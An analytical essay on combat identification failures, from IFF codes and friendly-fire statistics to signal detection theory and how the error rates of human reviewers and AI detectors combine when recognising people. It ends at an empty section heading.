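# Lessons from combat identification failures for AI-assisted recognition of people

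## What combat identification is and how it fails

Combat identification is the military term for working out whether something on a battlefield is friendly, hostile or neutral, well enough to decide whether to shoot at it. Soldiers have always sometimes made mistakes in doing this, killing their own side (friendly fire, or fratricide) or civilians. Since the Second World War, armed forces have introduced coded radio signals, radar, thermal sights and, recently, artificial intelligence to help. This history of failure is relevant to any AI that picks out, classifies or names people.

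On 15 December 2023 an Israeli soldier in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, saw three shirtless men come out of a building several dozen metres away, one carrying a stick with a white cloth on it. The soldier took them for a Hamas trap, opened fire and shouted "terrorists!" to the other troops. Two of the men died and the third ran. Commanders ordered the troops to hold their fire. About fifteen minutes later the battalion commander heard shouts for help in Hebrew and called to the man to come out. He came out, and two soldiers who had not heard the order to hold fire over the noise of a tank shot him dead. The three men were Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, Israelis kidnapped on 7 October. This account follows the Israeli army's own inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023), and The Times of Israel's *Initial IDF probe* (2023).

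### From detection to a decision

The US *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines combat identification as characterising detected objects to a degree "sufficient to support an engagement decision". How much evidence is needed therefore depends on the decision. A glimpse of movement in a treeline may justify watching it for longer without justifying firing into it. British doctrine defines the term more broadly. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (2006), by Dean and Handley, two analysts at the British defence ministry's laboratory, quotes a definition that also covers tactics and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of who is where.

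Three steps come before the decision. Detection is noticing that something is there, perhaps a movement among trees or a blip on a radar scope. Classification narrows down what it is. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, describes a gunner who sees a warm blob in a thermal sight and has to work out whether it is a rock or a vehicle, then whether it is wheeled or tracked, then whether it is a tank or a troop carrier. Identification is determining whose it is, which can be hard even when classification is perfect. An intelligence analyst looking at photographs of the interior of enemy territory assumes that every vehicle belongs to the enemy and wants to know its type, while the gunner may already know that the vehicle is a truck and need to know whose it is.

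Each step can fail separately. Dean and Handley report that observers in the 1991 war mistook two buzzards on a water tower for sentries in a lookout post, which is a failure of classification. An operator can also skip steps. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The only identification was the choice of where to send the drones.

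A wrong identification is often only the last of several failures that lead to an incident. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents (shots aimed at a visible target) in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It attributes 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentified targets, 19% to inexperience and the rest to unknown factors. In one computer simulation, friendly fire disappeared when the forces had perfect knowledge of everyone's position, and also when they had perfect identification devices. Preventing one of the failures is enough to prevent the incident, so it can be true both that better recognition would prevent most friendly fire and that better navigation would.

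### Asking the target and observing it

Identification methods are either cooperative, relying on the target to identify itself, or non-cooperative, using what the target reflects, emits or does.

The best-developed cooperative method is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question and answer. An interrogator, pointing the same way as the radar, sends a query at 1.03 gigahertz towards an object the radar has detected. A transponder on the object replies at 1.09 gigahertz, and the operator sees the reply beside the radar blip. In the older unencrypted modes, the reply has twelve time slots that each hold a pulse or nothing. This allows 2¹² = 4,096 possible replies, enough for an aircraft to report which one it is. Civilian air traffic control uses the same scheme.

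Without encryption, an enemy who learns the right answer can pass as a friend, and an enemy who sends the right question can make every friendly aircraft reveal its position. Encryption prevents both, because a transponder ignores a query without a valid code and an interrogator rejects a reply without one. An enemy could still record a genuine query and send it again, so the code has to change. Under Mode 4, in use since the 1960s, it changed once a day; under its successor, Mode 5, it changes every few seconds, according to Asia Times. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), also describes a last query just before weapon release, which can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

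A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because only someone with the equipment and the current code can give it. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. A silent aircraft may be hostile, but it may also be a neutral, an ally whose government never bought the system, or a friend with a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that IFF sorts targets into those that reply and those that do not, and that a target in the silent group is not necessarily hostile. The strength of silence as evidence depends on how many friends carry working transponders and how many of the aircraft in the area are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a force that dominates the air should expect an unidentified aircraft picked at random to be one of its own.

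The rules for air combat in the 1991 war reflected this. They required that the target had not replied to IFF, that there was a positive sign it was hostile, and that another source, such as a radar aircraft, had confirmed this. The F-18 was excluded from that combat because it lacked the equipment to meet those conditions. The Defense Science Board suspected that this exclusion led to the later decision to fit 450 F-18s with interrogators, at a cost of more than $200 million.

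Other cooperative methods are cheaper, but they too can identify only friends. Troops can fix coloured or heat-reflecting panels to a vehicle, or switch on an infrared beacon that shows up in night-vision goggles. An enemy with goggles can see the beacon too, and in 1993 a pair cost about a thousand dollars by mail. A vehicle can also broadcast its position so that other units' screens show it as a friend. A friend without a panel, a beacon or a working radio gets no protection, and the observer still has to read the mark correctly. Reuters' *Shocking moments US pilots realise they've targetted British troops in Iraq* recounts how American pilots in 2003 saw the orange panels on British vehicles and took them for rocket launchers.

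Unlike IFF, non-cooperative methods can provide positive evidence that a target is hostile, but that evidence is always an inference. Jet engine modulation, for example, identifies an aircraft's engine type from the slight frequency shifts in radar waves that enter the air intake and bounce off the spinning fan blades. But different aircraft can share an engine type, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. Working out a target's side from its type takes a further inference, which was safe while NATO and the Warsaw Pact each flew their own designs. In 1991, however, Syria, an ally, and Iraq, the enemy, had the same Soviet tanks.

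Behaviour is also evidence of this sort, but it is harder to interpret. A unit that crosses the expected line of advance looks hostile but may be lost. In training exercises, air defence crews who had just come under mock attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, even though the aircraft itself was no different.

The Defense Science Board described a general procedure in which a classifier compares features of the target with stored templates, and a person or computer combines the results with other sources to label the target friendly, hostile, neutral or "don't know". The rules of engagement set how strong the evidence must be before anyone fires. An AI object detector is a related kind of classifier, a trained model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. The score measures how well a patch of image fits what the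 model learned from its training examples. It does not show whose side the thing is on unless something visible establishes that.

### Why people are harder

Developers of identification systems have mostly worked on identifying machines. NAVAIR, the US naval aviation command, planned to put Mode 5 transponders on nearly every crewed and uncrewed vessel and aircraft of the Navy, Army and Coast Guard, according to its *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that programmes for soldiers on foot were only at the planning stage. The ideas included uniforms that reflect chosen wavelengths, a descendant of the mirrors that some First World War troops wore on the backs of their trench coats. Three years later the Defense Science Board expected soldiers to keep relying on tactics, training and procedures. Some units have carried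 position trackers since then, but a soldier without one still depends on others recognising him correctly. In Ukrinform's *Russian assault units increasingly hit by friendly fire near Pokrovsk*, a partisan group opposed to Moscow claims that Russian drone operators frequently hit their own infantry because the soldiers lack identification markings. The group has every reason to exaggerate, but missing markings are an ordinary cause of friendly fire.

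Civilians have even less. Their cooperative signals are a white cloth, raised hands or a shout, which anyone can imitate. In the five days before the Shejaiya shooting, troops found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, heard Hebrew cries of "hostages" from inside a building during a firefight, and saw drone footage of signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages". They took each for bait because Hamas had lured them towards booby traps before. IFF uses encryption to prevent such imitation. Without that protection, a receiver who expects deception will discount honest signals too. The IDF (2023) said at a press briefing that no civilians were moving in the area at the time, so the soldiers had little reason to expect anyone but fighters.

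Non-cooperative methods also work much less well on people. A tank's outline at least shows that it is a weapon, but a person's outline does not show whether they are a fighter, and a fighter in civilian clothes has no uniform to identify them. A person's status can also change. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or whom wounds have put out of action. In case of doubt, it requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. Status therefore depends on what someone is doing, and sometimes on what they did a few minutes ago, which a single image may not show.

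### What kind of person, and which person

"Recognising people" covers two tasks. One is judging what kind of person someone is, such as a fighter or civilian, a threat or bystander. The other is establishing who the person is by matching a face, voice, gait or other trait to a record.

The soldier at the window in Shejaiya tried to judge only what kind of person he was seeing, not who it was. Afterwards the chief of staff ordered troops to learn more about the hostages in their area, including their locations and photographs. Photographs help establish who someone is, and they would work rather like IFF. A soldier who recognises a hostage's face has good evidence that the person must not be shot, but a face that matches no photograph may belong to a fighter, a civilian or a hostage whose appearance has changed in two months of captivity. With a watchlist of wanted fighters, by contrast,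 a match counts towards attack, and the lack of a match does not show that someone is a civilian.

The tasks also differ in how anyone could check the answer. Examiners can usually establish a person's identity later, as they did with the three bodies from Shejaiya. Whether a dead man was a fighter may stay in dispute permanently, because the parties disagree about what he did or about what counts as fighting. Accuracy is then hard to measure, since calculating an error rate requires knowing the right answer. Identity alone also never justifies an attack. A system can correctly match a face to a record that wrongly lists the person as a fighter, and a strike based on that match will repeat the record's mistake.

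### Four outcomes and who bears them

Any yes-or-no judgement about a target has four possible outcomes.

| | A lawful target | Not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged a target** | Hit | False alarm: the cost falls on the comrade, civilian or captive under fire |
| **Judged not a target** | Miss: the cost falls on the observer and the observer's own side | Correct rejection |

Dean and Handley list the consequences of both kinds of identification mistake: friendly and civilian casualties when forces attack the wrong people, and enemies who manoeuvre unhindered when forces fail to recognise them. They also list lost tempo, which results from being unable to decide, as when an advance halts because nobody can tell what is ahead.

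With the same evidence, an observer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Lowering the decision threshold (the strength of evidence at which a person or machine identifies something as a target) means fewer misses but more false alarms. Armed forces set the threshold according to how much harm each mistake would do them. In wartime, US Navy crews defending an aircraft carrier, a single, extremely valuable ship, assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile until shown otherwise. Fighter crews defending a wide area with further defences behind them assume that an unknown aircraft might be a friend. Tank crews behave more like the carrier's defenders, because the tank that fires first usually wins and their own lives are at risk.

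Both American studies, and later Dean and Handley, include the same chart. As the rules for opening fire loosen, deaths from friendly fire rise and deaths from enemy fire fall, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. The Defense Science Board concluded that minimizing fratricide usually does not minimize total casualties. That is correct for the force's own losses, but the chart leaves out civilians. A commander who set the threshold at the lowest total would do so without considering a large share of the people harmed by false alarms.

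Fear lowers the threshold further, sometimes more than the danger warrants. The Israeli chief of staff found that the three men had not moved threateningly and that it would have been right to confirm who they were before firing. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly judged that in many friendly-fire incidents in 1991, the shooter was in no imminent danger and could have taken longer. Remote and automated weapons ought to help because their operators are not in the line of fire, though troops near the target may be. Whether operators use the extra time to look again is an empirical question.

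### What remains to be asked of AI

Three questions follow for AI that recognises people. The first is how it changes the mix of errors, since a model may detect fighters whom a tired sentry would miss but also flag farmers whom the sentry would have let pass. The second is whose errors dominate when a person and a machine decide together. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a device with 90% reliability would be adequate as a last check on top of human eyes and common sense but disastrous as a replacement for them, so how the device is used matters as much as the device itself. The third question is what proof armed forces and other users have demanded before trusting identification systems.

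The evidence is uneven. Casualty counts record little besides the false alarms that somebody noticed. Dean and Handley complain that near misses are not routinely reported the way they are in air traffic control. An accident investigation can explain one failure in detail but cannot show how often the same conditions ended well. Laboratory experiments and tests of AI models can count all four outcomes, because the testers know the right answers, but they do not reproduce the fear of dying. Records of AI in actual use come from situations where people do have that fear, but the right answers are often unknown. Acceptance standards, the tests that a system must pass before use, show how much error the people responsible were prepared to accept.

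## How error rates combine when a person and a machine decide together

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms mathematically. Researchers developed it in the early 1950s from the problem of spotting aircraft on radar. An observer, human or machine, has only evidence of some strength for judging whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. Suppose an observer watches men on a road through a drone's camera and scores each for how much he resembles a fighter. Fighters score higher on average, but light, distance and posture vary, so a farmer carrying a spade may outscore a fighter with a rifle under his coat. A plot of the two groups' scores shows two overlapping bell curves.

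The distance between the peaks of the curves, counted in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). On the same plot the threshold is a vertical line, and the observer calls everyone to the right of it a target. An examiner can recover the sensitivity from the share of fighters to the right of the line (the hit rate) and the share of civilians there (the false-alarm rate):

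d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The sensitivity index d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that catches 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29.

Moving the decision threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires a higher d′, the measure of how well the observer can tell the two cases apart, and that takes a better sensor, more training, a longer look or another source. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, therefore recommends judging analysts by d′ rather than by their hit rate, which anyone can increase by raising more alarms.

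In experiments, people shift their decision thresholds when the consequences of a miss or a false alarm change. McClelland suspects that a well-known disaster has the same effect. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet without judging it hostile. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Stark crew's miss may well have made captains in the Gulf readier to fire, but two incidents are too few to separate the effect of a lower threshold from that of worse evidence aboard the Vincennes.

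### Why most flags can be wrong

The probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of fighters among everyone examined. By Bayes' rule, after a flag, the odds that the person is a fighter equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district holds 1,000 people, of whom 5 are fighters. A detector that catches 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians will flag, on average, 4.75 fighters and 49.75 civilians, so about 9% of its flags are right. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 95/5 = 19, from 1:199 to 19:199. That is strong evidence, but because fighters are so rare in the district, the flagged person is still probably a civilian.

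McClelland works through a drug test with the same two error rates in a company where 2% of employees take drugs, and finds that 28% of positive results are right. The difference from the invented detector's 9% comes entirely from the base rate. Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector classifies 95% of people correctly, but never flagging anyone would be correct for 99.5%.

Changing the threshold helps, but reducing one type of error increases the other. The table shows the same detector at three thresholds, with d′ fixed at 3.29 and assuming both bell curves have the same width.

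| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged (of 5) | Civilians flagged (of 995) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83% | 1% | 4.2 | 10 | 29% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| Loose | 99% | 17% | 4.95 | 167 | 3% |

The best setting depends on the base rate as well as on the harm each mistake does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the standard rule in their model of an operator working with an automatic weapon. The rule is to multiply the odds against a target by the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss, and to decide "target" only when the evidence is at least that many times likelier to come from a target than from a non-target. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the invented detector should flag only people whose appearance is at least 199 times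 likelier in a fighter than in a civilian. The middle setting flags anyone whose appearance is even slightly likelier in a fighter, which is best only if missing a fighter is 199 times as bad as flagging a civilian. That may be reasonable for a list of people worth a second look, but it is very hard to defend for a list of people to shoot.

### Adding a reviewer

A reviewer checks the 54.5 flagged people and approves 90% of the real fighters, or 4.275 of them. A reviewer who judges independently and approves 20% of the false flags also approves 9.95 civilians, so about 30% of the people approved are fighters. If the reviewer defers to the machine and approves 80% of the false flags, the number of civilians approved rises to 39.8 and about 10% of the people approved are fighters, which is barely better than the machine alone.

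Even the independent reviewer achieves little more here than the strict threshold did, since the detector alone could have flagged 4.2 fighters and 10 civilians. A fair test would compare the reviewer and detector together with the detector alone at its best setting. In practice the reviewer may help more than these figures suggest, because real evidence seldom follows bell curves at the extremes and a person may know things the detector has no access to, such as that a wedding is taking place.

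Even a careful operator may defer to the machine. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, reports that people use an identification aid according to their trust in it, which does not always match its reliability. Douer and Meyer's operator is perfectly rational and knows the machine's error rates, yet still defers. They measure the operator's causal share as the fraction of the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share ranges from 0, when the classification determines whether the weapon fires, to 1, when it has no bearing. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than double the operator's, the share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are good and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. By the same formula, the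 independent reviewer in the invented example has a share of about 42%, and the reviewer who leans on the machine has about 15%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can mislead, because the person may be held responsible for outcomes they hardly influence. However, their measure of responsibility counts how often the person changes the result and ignores how much each change matters, so a reviewer whose one intervention in a year prevented a massacre would have a share of responsibility near zero.

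In the model, the operator's share of the decision also depends on how far their threshold is from the machine's. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, that share is under 10% if the two thresholds are similar, but it rises to 40–50% if they differ more than tenfold. A reviewer who gives civilian deaths much more weight than the designers did will therefore rationally overrule the machine more often.

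### Errors that go together

Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine have unrelated evidence, for instance an optical image for one and an electromagnetic signature for the other. But the reviewer often looks at the same picture that the detector processed. Multiplying the error rates then gives the wrong answer, even if the reviewer ignores the machine.

Suppose, in the same invented district, that a tenth of the civilians look like fighters from the air, perhaps because they carry long tools. The detector flags 41% of these lookalikes and 1% of the other civilians, which averages to the same 5% as before. A reviewer shown people at random, with no flags, would wrongly approve 92% of the lookalikes and 12% of the rest, which averages to 20%. Multiplying 5% by 20% would suggest that 1% of civilians, about 10 people, are both flagged and approved. The actual number is 38.6,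 because most of the civilians the detector flags are lookalikes, whom the reviewer usually approves. About 10% of the people approved are fighters, the same share as with the reviewer who relied on the machine.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula in a study of radiologists who use software to look for breast cancer:

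P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the person and the machine tend to err on the same cases. In the district it is 0.0288, which raises the predicted 1% to 3.9%. If it is negative, each tends to be right where the other is wrong, and the second check catches more errors than multiplying the two error rates would predict.

Strigini and colleagues also note that the causes of such a system's errors are difficult to diagnose from its results. When readers fail more often on cases where the machine has failed, the machine may have misled them, or those cases may be hard. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has decided would prevent deference, but it would not help reviewers identify the men with long tools, which takes a different sensor or someone who knows the area.

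How much a better machine helps also depends on the difficult cases. In Strigini and colleagues' numerical illustration, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult, and a reader using the software misses 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's misses tenfold lowers that to 18.7% if the improvement is on the easy cases and to 17.1% if it is on the difficult ones. Even with flawless software, the reader would miss almost 17%, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has correctly marked. If 20% of cancers were difficult instead of 10%, the reader with the original software would miss 23.5%, so a trial whose mix of cases differs from the field's gives the wrong miss rate for the field.

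People tend not to allow for shared evidence when they see two sources agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags from independent evidence mean an 83.1% chance. If both flags come from the same X-ray, the second adds little, and the chance stays much closer to 6.5%. The paper calls the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent "correlation neglect". In its model, when the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, a weak AI makes a person who neglects the overlap decide worse than they would alone. A stronger AI that draws on the same information overlaps just as much, but it may add enough to outweigh the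 harm. A new kind of sensor can reduce the overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the more the person's and the machine's errors coincide, the better the machine must be, or the worse the person, before relying on the machine is justified.

A machine can sometimes be a more independent check on a person's judgment than a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research finding that people's decisions resemble other people's more than they resemble a machine's. The paper analyses a procedure in which one person and a machine judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. This procedure can beat a majority vote of people, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate than they are, when people strongly tend to make the same errors as each other but not as the machine. The advantage would shrink if the machine had learned from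 labels supplied by the same kind of analysts.

Any number of checks can fail if they rely on records with the same fault. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it to be the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The CIA director, George Tenet, later told Congress that officers had used a severely flawed method to locate the headquarters, that no database for validating targets held the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review process noticed either error. A CIA statement issued during the inquiry blamed the failure of the checks mainly on the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the national mapping agency and the US European Command. Although these were separate organisations, their records all had the same gap. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a face match will not catch a wrong entry on a list of suspects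 by looking the name up on that same list.

### Whose errors dominate

A wrong outcome can begin with the machine, the person, or data that both relied on. The practical way to identify the source is to ask which single correction would have prevented the outcome.

| Where the error began | What happened | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The machine gave a wrong answer and the person accepted it | A better model, a stricter threshold, or a reviewer with other evidence |
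| Person | The person made a wrong judgement and kept it, or overrode a correct machine | More weight on the machine's answer, or a second opinion |
| Shared data | A wrong record or misleading image led both to the same answer | A corrected record or a new source |

Some errors have two causes. In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an officer's method put the intended target in the wrong place, and the databases used to check it did not show the embassy there. Fixing either problem would have prevented the strike, but adding another reviewer who used the same databases would not have. Counting the corrections that would have prevented each incident is therefore more useful than assigning each incident to one culprit.

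The order in which the detector and the reviewer work also limits which errors are possible. In the invented district, the reviewer sees only flagged people, so the detector must have wrongly flagged every civilian the reviewer wrongly approves. On average, the detector misses 0.25 fighters and the reviewer wrongly rejects another 0.475. A reviewer who sees only flagged people can remove false alarms and add misses, but cannot recover anyone the detector missed.

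*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight types, according to whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right or wrong. It covers seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, 352 final answers were wrong. Doctors had kept their own wrong answer against correct advice in 238 of these (68%), and had dropped a right answer for wrong advice in only 21. In a study of bowel lesions, 2,090 final answers were wrong. The doctor's first answer and the AI's advice had both been wrong in 54% of these, and the doctor had given up a right answer for wrong advice in another 26%.

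Failures in the knee study came mainly from the doctors' own errors, while most in the bowel study were ones that neither the doctor nor the machine could correct. In six of the seven studies, doctors kept a wrong answer despite good advice more often than they gave up a right one for bad advice. This is probably partly because they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. A reviewer working through a queue of flags has no earlier answer to defend, so could easily accept wrong flags more often than reject correct ones.

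Campagner and colleagues also derive a test for whether a person and a machine together will be more accurate than either alone. If nobody overturns an answer on which the two agree, the pair will be more accurate than both exactly when, in cases of disagreement, decisions that side with the person are right more often than wrong and so are decisions that side with the machine. In the knee study, doctors sided with themselves against the AI 440 times and were right 202 times, less than half. The doctors alone were right in 76% of cases, the AI alone in 80%, and the doctors with the AI in 77%. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the combination was less accurate than the AI alone, and in the other three it was more accurate than both.

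An armed force could run the same test if it recorded each reviewer's opinion before showing the machine's answer and later learned who the people in the images were. It would need to examine the cases in which both the reviewer and the machine were wrong, because the counts alone would not show whether the cause was a bad record, a hard image or coincidence.

### Rate and volume

All these rates describe errors per person examined, and a machine can examine far more people. Suppose that before the detector arrived, a team in the invented district examined 1,000 people a day and wrongly approved 2% of the civilians, about 20 people. The detector with the independent reviewer halves the rate to 1%, but if it also lets the force examine 20,000 people a day, the number of wrongly approved civilians rises to 199 a day. The total rises whenever the number of people examined grows by a larger factor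 than the error rate falls.

The force would also find many more fighters, so whether it has gained depends on what it does to the people it approves. However, the proportion of approved people who are fighters is unlikely to hold steady. If the first 1,000 people lived near the fighting and the wider search takes in areas where only one person in a thousand is a fighter, about 8% of the people approved there will be fighters instead of 30%, even with the same detector and reviewer. Reviewing also gets harder. Twenty thousand people produce about 1,090 flags a day, which leaves one reviewer on an eight-hour shift 26 seconds for each. If the hurry led the independent reviewer to pass 80% of false flags, the force would wrongly approve 796 civilians a day.

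A force may also respond to a more sensitive aid by lowering its threshold. Dean and Handley compare this with driving, where people whose cars have seat belts, crumple zones and air bags feel safer and take greater risks. Troops with a better identification aid may likewise fire sooner and at longer range, and so make as many mistakes as before.

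## Counts of friendly fire and of civilians mistaken for fighters

### Where the 2% came from

For decades American military writers put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. *Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992), a paper by a doctor in the US Army Surgeon General's office, traces the number to Alexandre Percin, a French general who published a polemic in 1921 against his own army's handling of artillery. A 1915 survey of hospitals behind the front had found that French shells caused 2.2% of the artillery wounds. Percin applied that rate to the 3.3 million French artillery casualties of the whole war and estimated that French shells had caused about 75,000 of them. The survey missed men who died before reaching a hospital and men hit by French rifles or machine guns. Percin called the rate "certainly far below reality" but used it because all sides would accept it.

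The US Infantry School repeated Percin's figure of 75,000 in a textbook but left out his doubts about it. Shrader (1982) later collected 269 incidents in *Amicicide*, mostly American ones from the Second World War, and concluded that friendly fire caused "something less than 2 percent" of battle casualties. The incidents could not yield a percentage because nobody knew how many others had happened, so Shrader had only a few scattered figures to go on. Percin's 75,000 was 1.5% of all French casualties. Two of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea were victims of friendly fire. Official tables attributed 1.9% of the Korean War's wounded to accidents with their own weapons, and 2.85% of hostile deaths in Vietnam to "misadventure", a heading that nobody had clearly defined.

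Shrader warned that speculation on such thin data was likely to mislead, but later writers repeated the 2% figure without the warning. In 1993 Shrader disowned it, telling the Washington Post that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived". *Errors in the Heat of Battle*, a 2007 review by Wilson, Salas and colleagues, still listed 2% alongside estimates of 17% and 21%, as one side of an open dispute.

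### Surveys that looked at every casualty

The Office of Technology Assessment rejected the 2% figure for friendly fire in 1993 because the share of casualties was higher in every case with good records. Most of those records were casualty surveys that Sa'adah had found in army medical literature. Lists of friendly fire incidents include only the cases that somebody noticed and reported, but a casualty survey covers everyone killed or wounded in a defined stretch of fighting, and investigators try to establish what hit each person.

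James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, made the earliest of these surveys on New Georgia in 1943 and in Burma in 1944. He kept a diary of the casualties reaching his aid station and asked survivors in the rest camps how the casualties had happened. He was mainly interested in body armour. His friendly-fire count included accidents, such as a soldier who shot himself when the trigger of his submachine gun caught on a twig. Sa'adah removed the accidents to fit the army's newer definition, which covers only fire meant for the enemy, and the friendly-fire share fell from 18% to 14%.

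On Bougainville in 1944, a team of surgeons, a pathologist and technicians studied casualties in two divisions for 66 days, using interviews, X-rays and recovered bullets and fragments. The team also autopsied about a hundred of the dead. Friendly fire accounted for 24% of the autopsied deaths, against 15% of all deaths in the survey. The gap may be due to chance, since the team chose which bodies to autopsy based on its workload and the bodies' condition, or autopsies may catch cases that interviews miss.

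The Vietnam survey recorded which weapon caused each wound, but it was not designed to count friendly fire. Sa'adah later added up the wounds from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery. This total would wrongly include wounds from any M16s the enemy had captured. It is probably still too low, because it leaves out hand grenades and mortars, which both sides used and which were a major source of friendly fire.

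| Fighting | Casualties examined | Friendly-fire share of the dead | Friendly-fire share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 10% (of 500 autopsies) | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% |

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested from this evidence that 15–20% "may be the norm", which is higher than the surveys support. The three older ones give 11–14% of all casualties, and two of them cover infantry fighting at close quarters in jungle, which may not resemble a tank battle or an air campaign. The surveys are still strong enough evidence to reject the 2% figure.

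The Gulf War figure of 24% is 35 deaths out of 146. The Office of Technology Assessment also gives the total as 148, which yields the same percentage. The depleted-uranium rounds that American tanks fired left a distinctive trace on whatever they hit, and this evidence helped show that friendly fire was more common than anyone had suspected. Sa'adah still regards the Gulf figures as minimums, because investigators did not examine every casualty with an open mind about its cause, and the commanders who reported friendly fire might themselves be punished after an investigation.

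### Share of what?

Friendly fire's share of deaths can rise simply because the enemy killed fewer people. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 American battle deaths, a share of 24%, and other causes accounted for 111. Had the enemy been ten times as deadly, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total, and the share would probably have seemed normal.

The friendly fire share depends as much on which deaths are counted. In the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, according to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), friendly fire killed 6 of the 33 British service members who died, or 18%. But 17 of the 33 died in accidents, and friendly fire accounts for 43% of the 14 known to have been killed by either side's fire. Counting only deaths from either side's fire raises the American share less, from 14% to 17%, because such fire caused a much larger share of American deaths.

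One remedy is to divide the counts by exposure. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) divides British incidents by "unit-days", where one unit-day is a battalion-sized unit on the battlefield for one day. The rate was 0.08 incidents per unit-day in the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 in the Gulf in 1991 and 0.07 in Iraq in 2003. A sample from one division in Normandy in 1944 gave about 0.1. Syms, an analyst at the British defence ministry's laboratory, concluded that the rate depends more on human factors than on technology. The comparison is rough. The 1991 rate is more than twice any of the others, which Syms attributes to the pace of the fighting, and the Normandy sample omits incidents that nobody wrote down. Still, these rates give no sign that sixty years of better sensors reduced friendly fire.

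Exercises provide a better denominator for friendly fire rates, the number of times anyone fired. The British National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002) reports that 12% of all engagements in army exercises analysed in 1995 would have involved friendly fire. The figure was 15% for naval close fire support engagements involving British forces in joint exercises with the United States. The US Army's National Training Center in California uses lasers in place of bullets and sensors that record most hits, but simulates artillery by other means. In its exercises, 3.6% of artillery missions hit friendly troops. Only about a third of the missions hit anyone, so roughly one in ten of those hit friendly troops.

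These are estimates of how often a decision to fire is wrong, which is also the rate that matters for a machine's "target" labels. Each estimate is specific to the mock battle that produced it. The British exercises simulated intense ground combat between equal forces, and no participant in any of these exercises feared for their life.

### Causes

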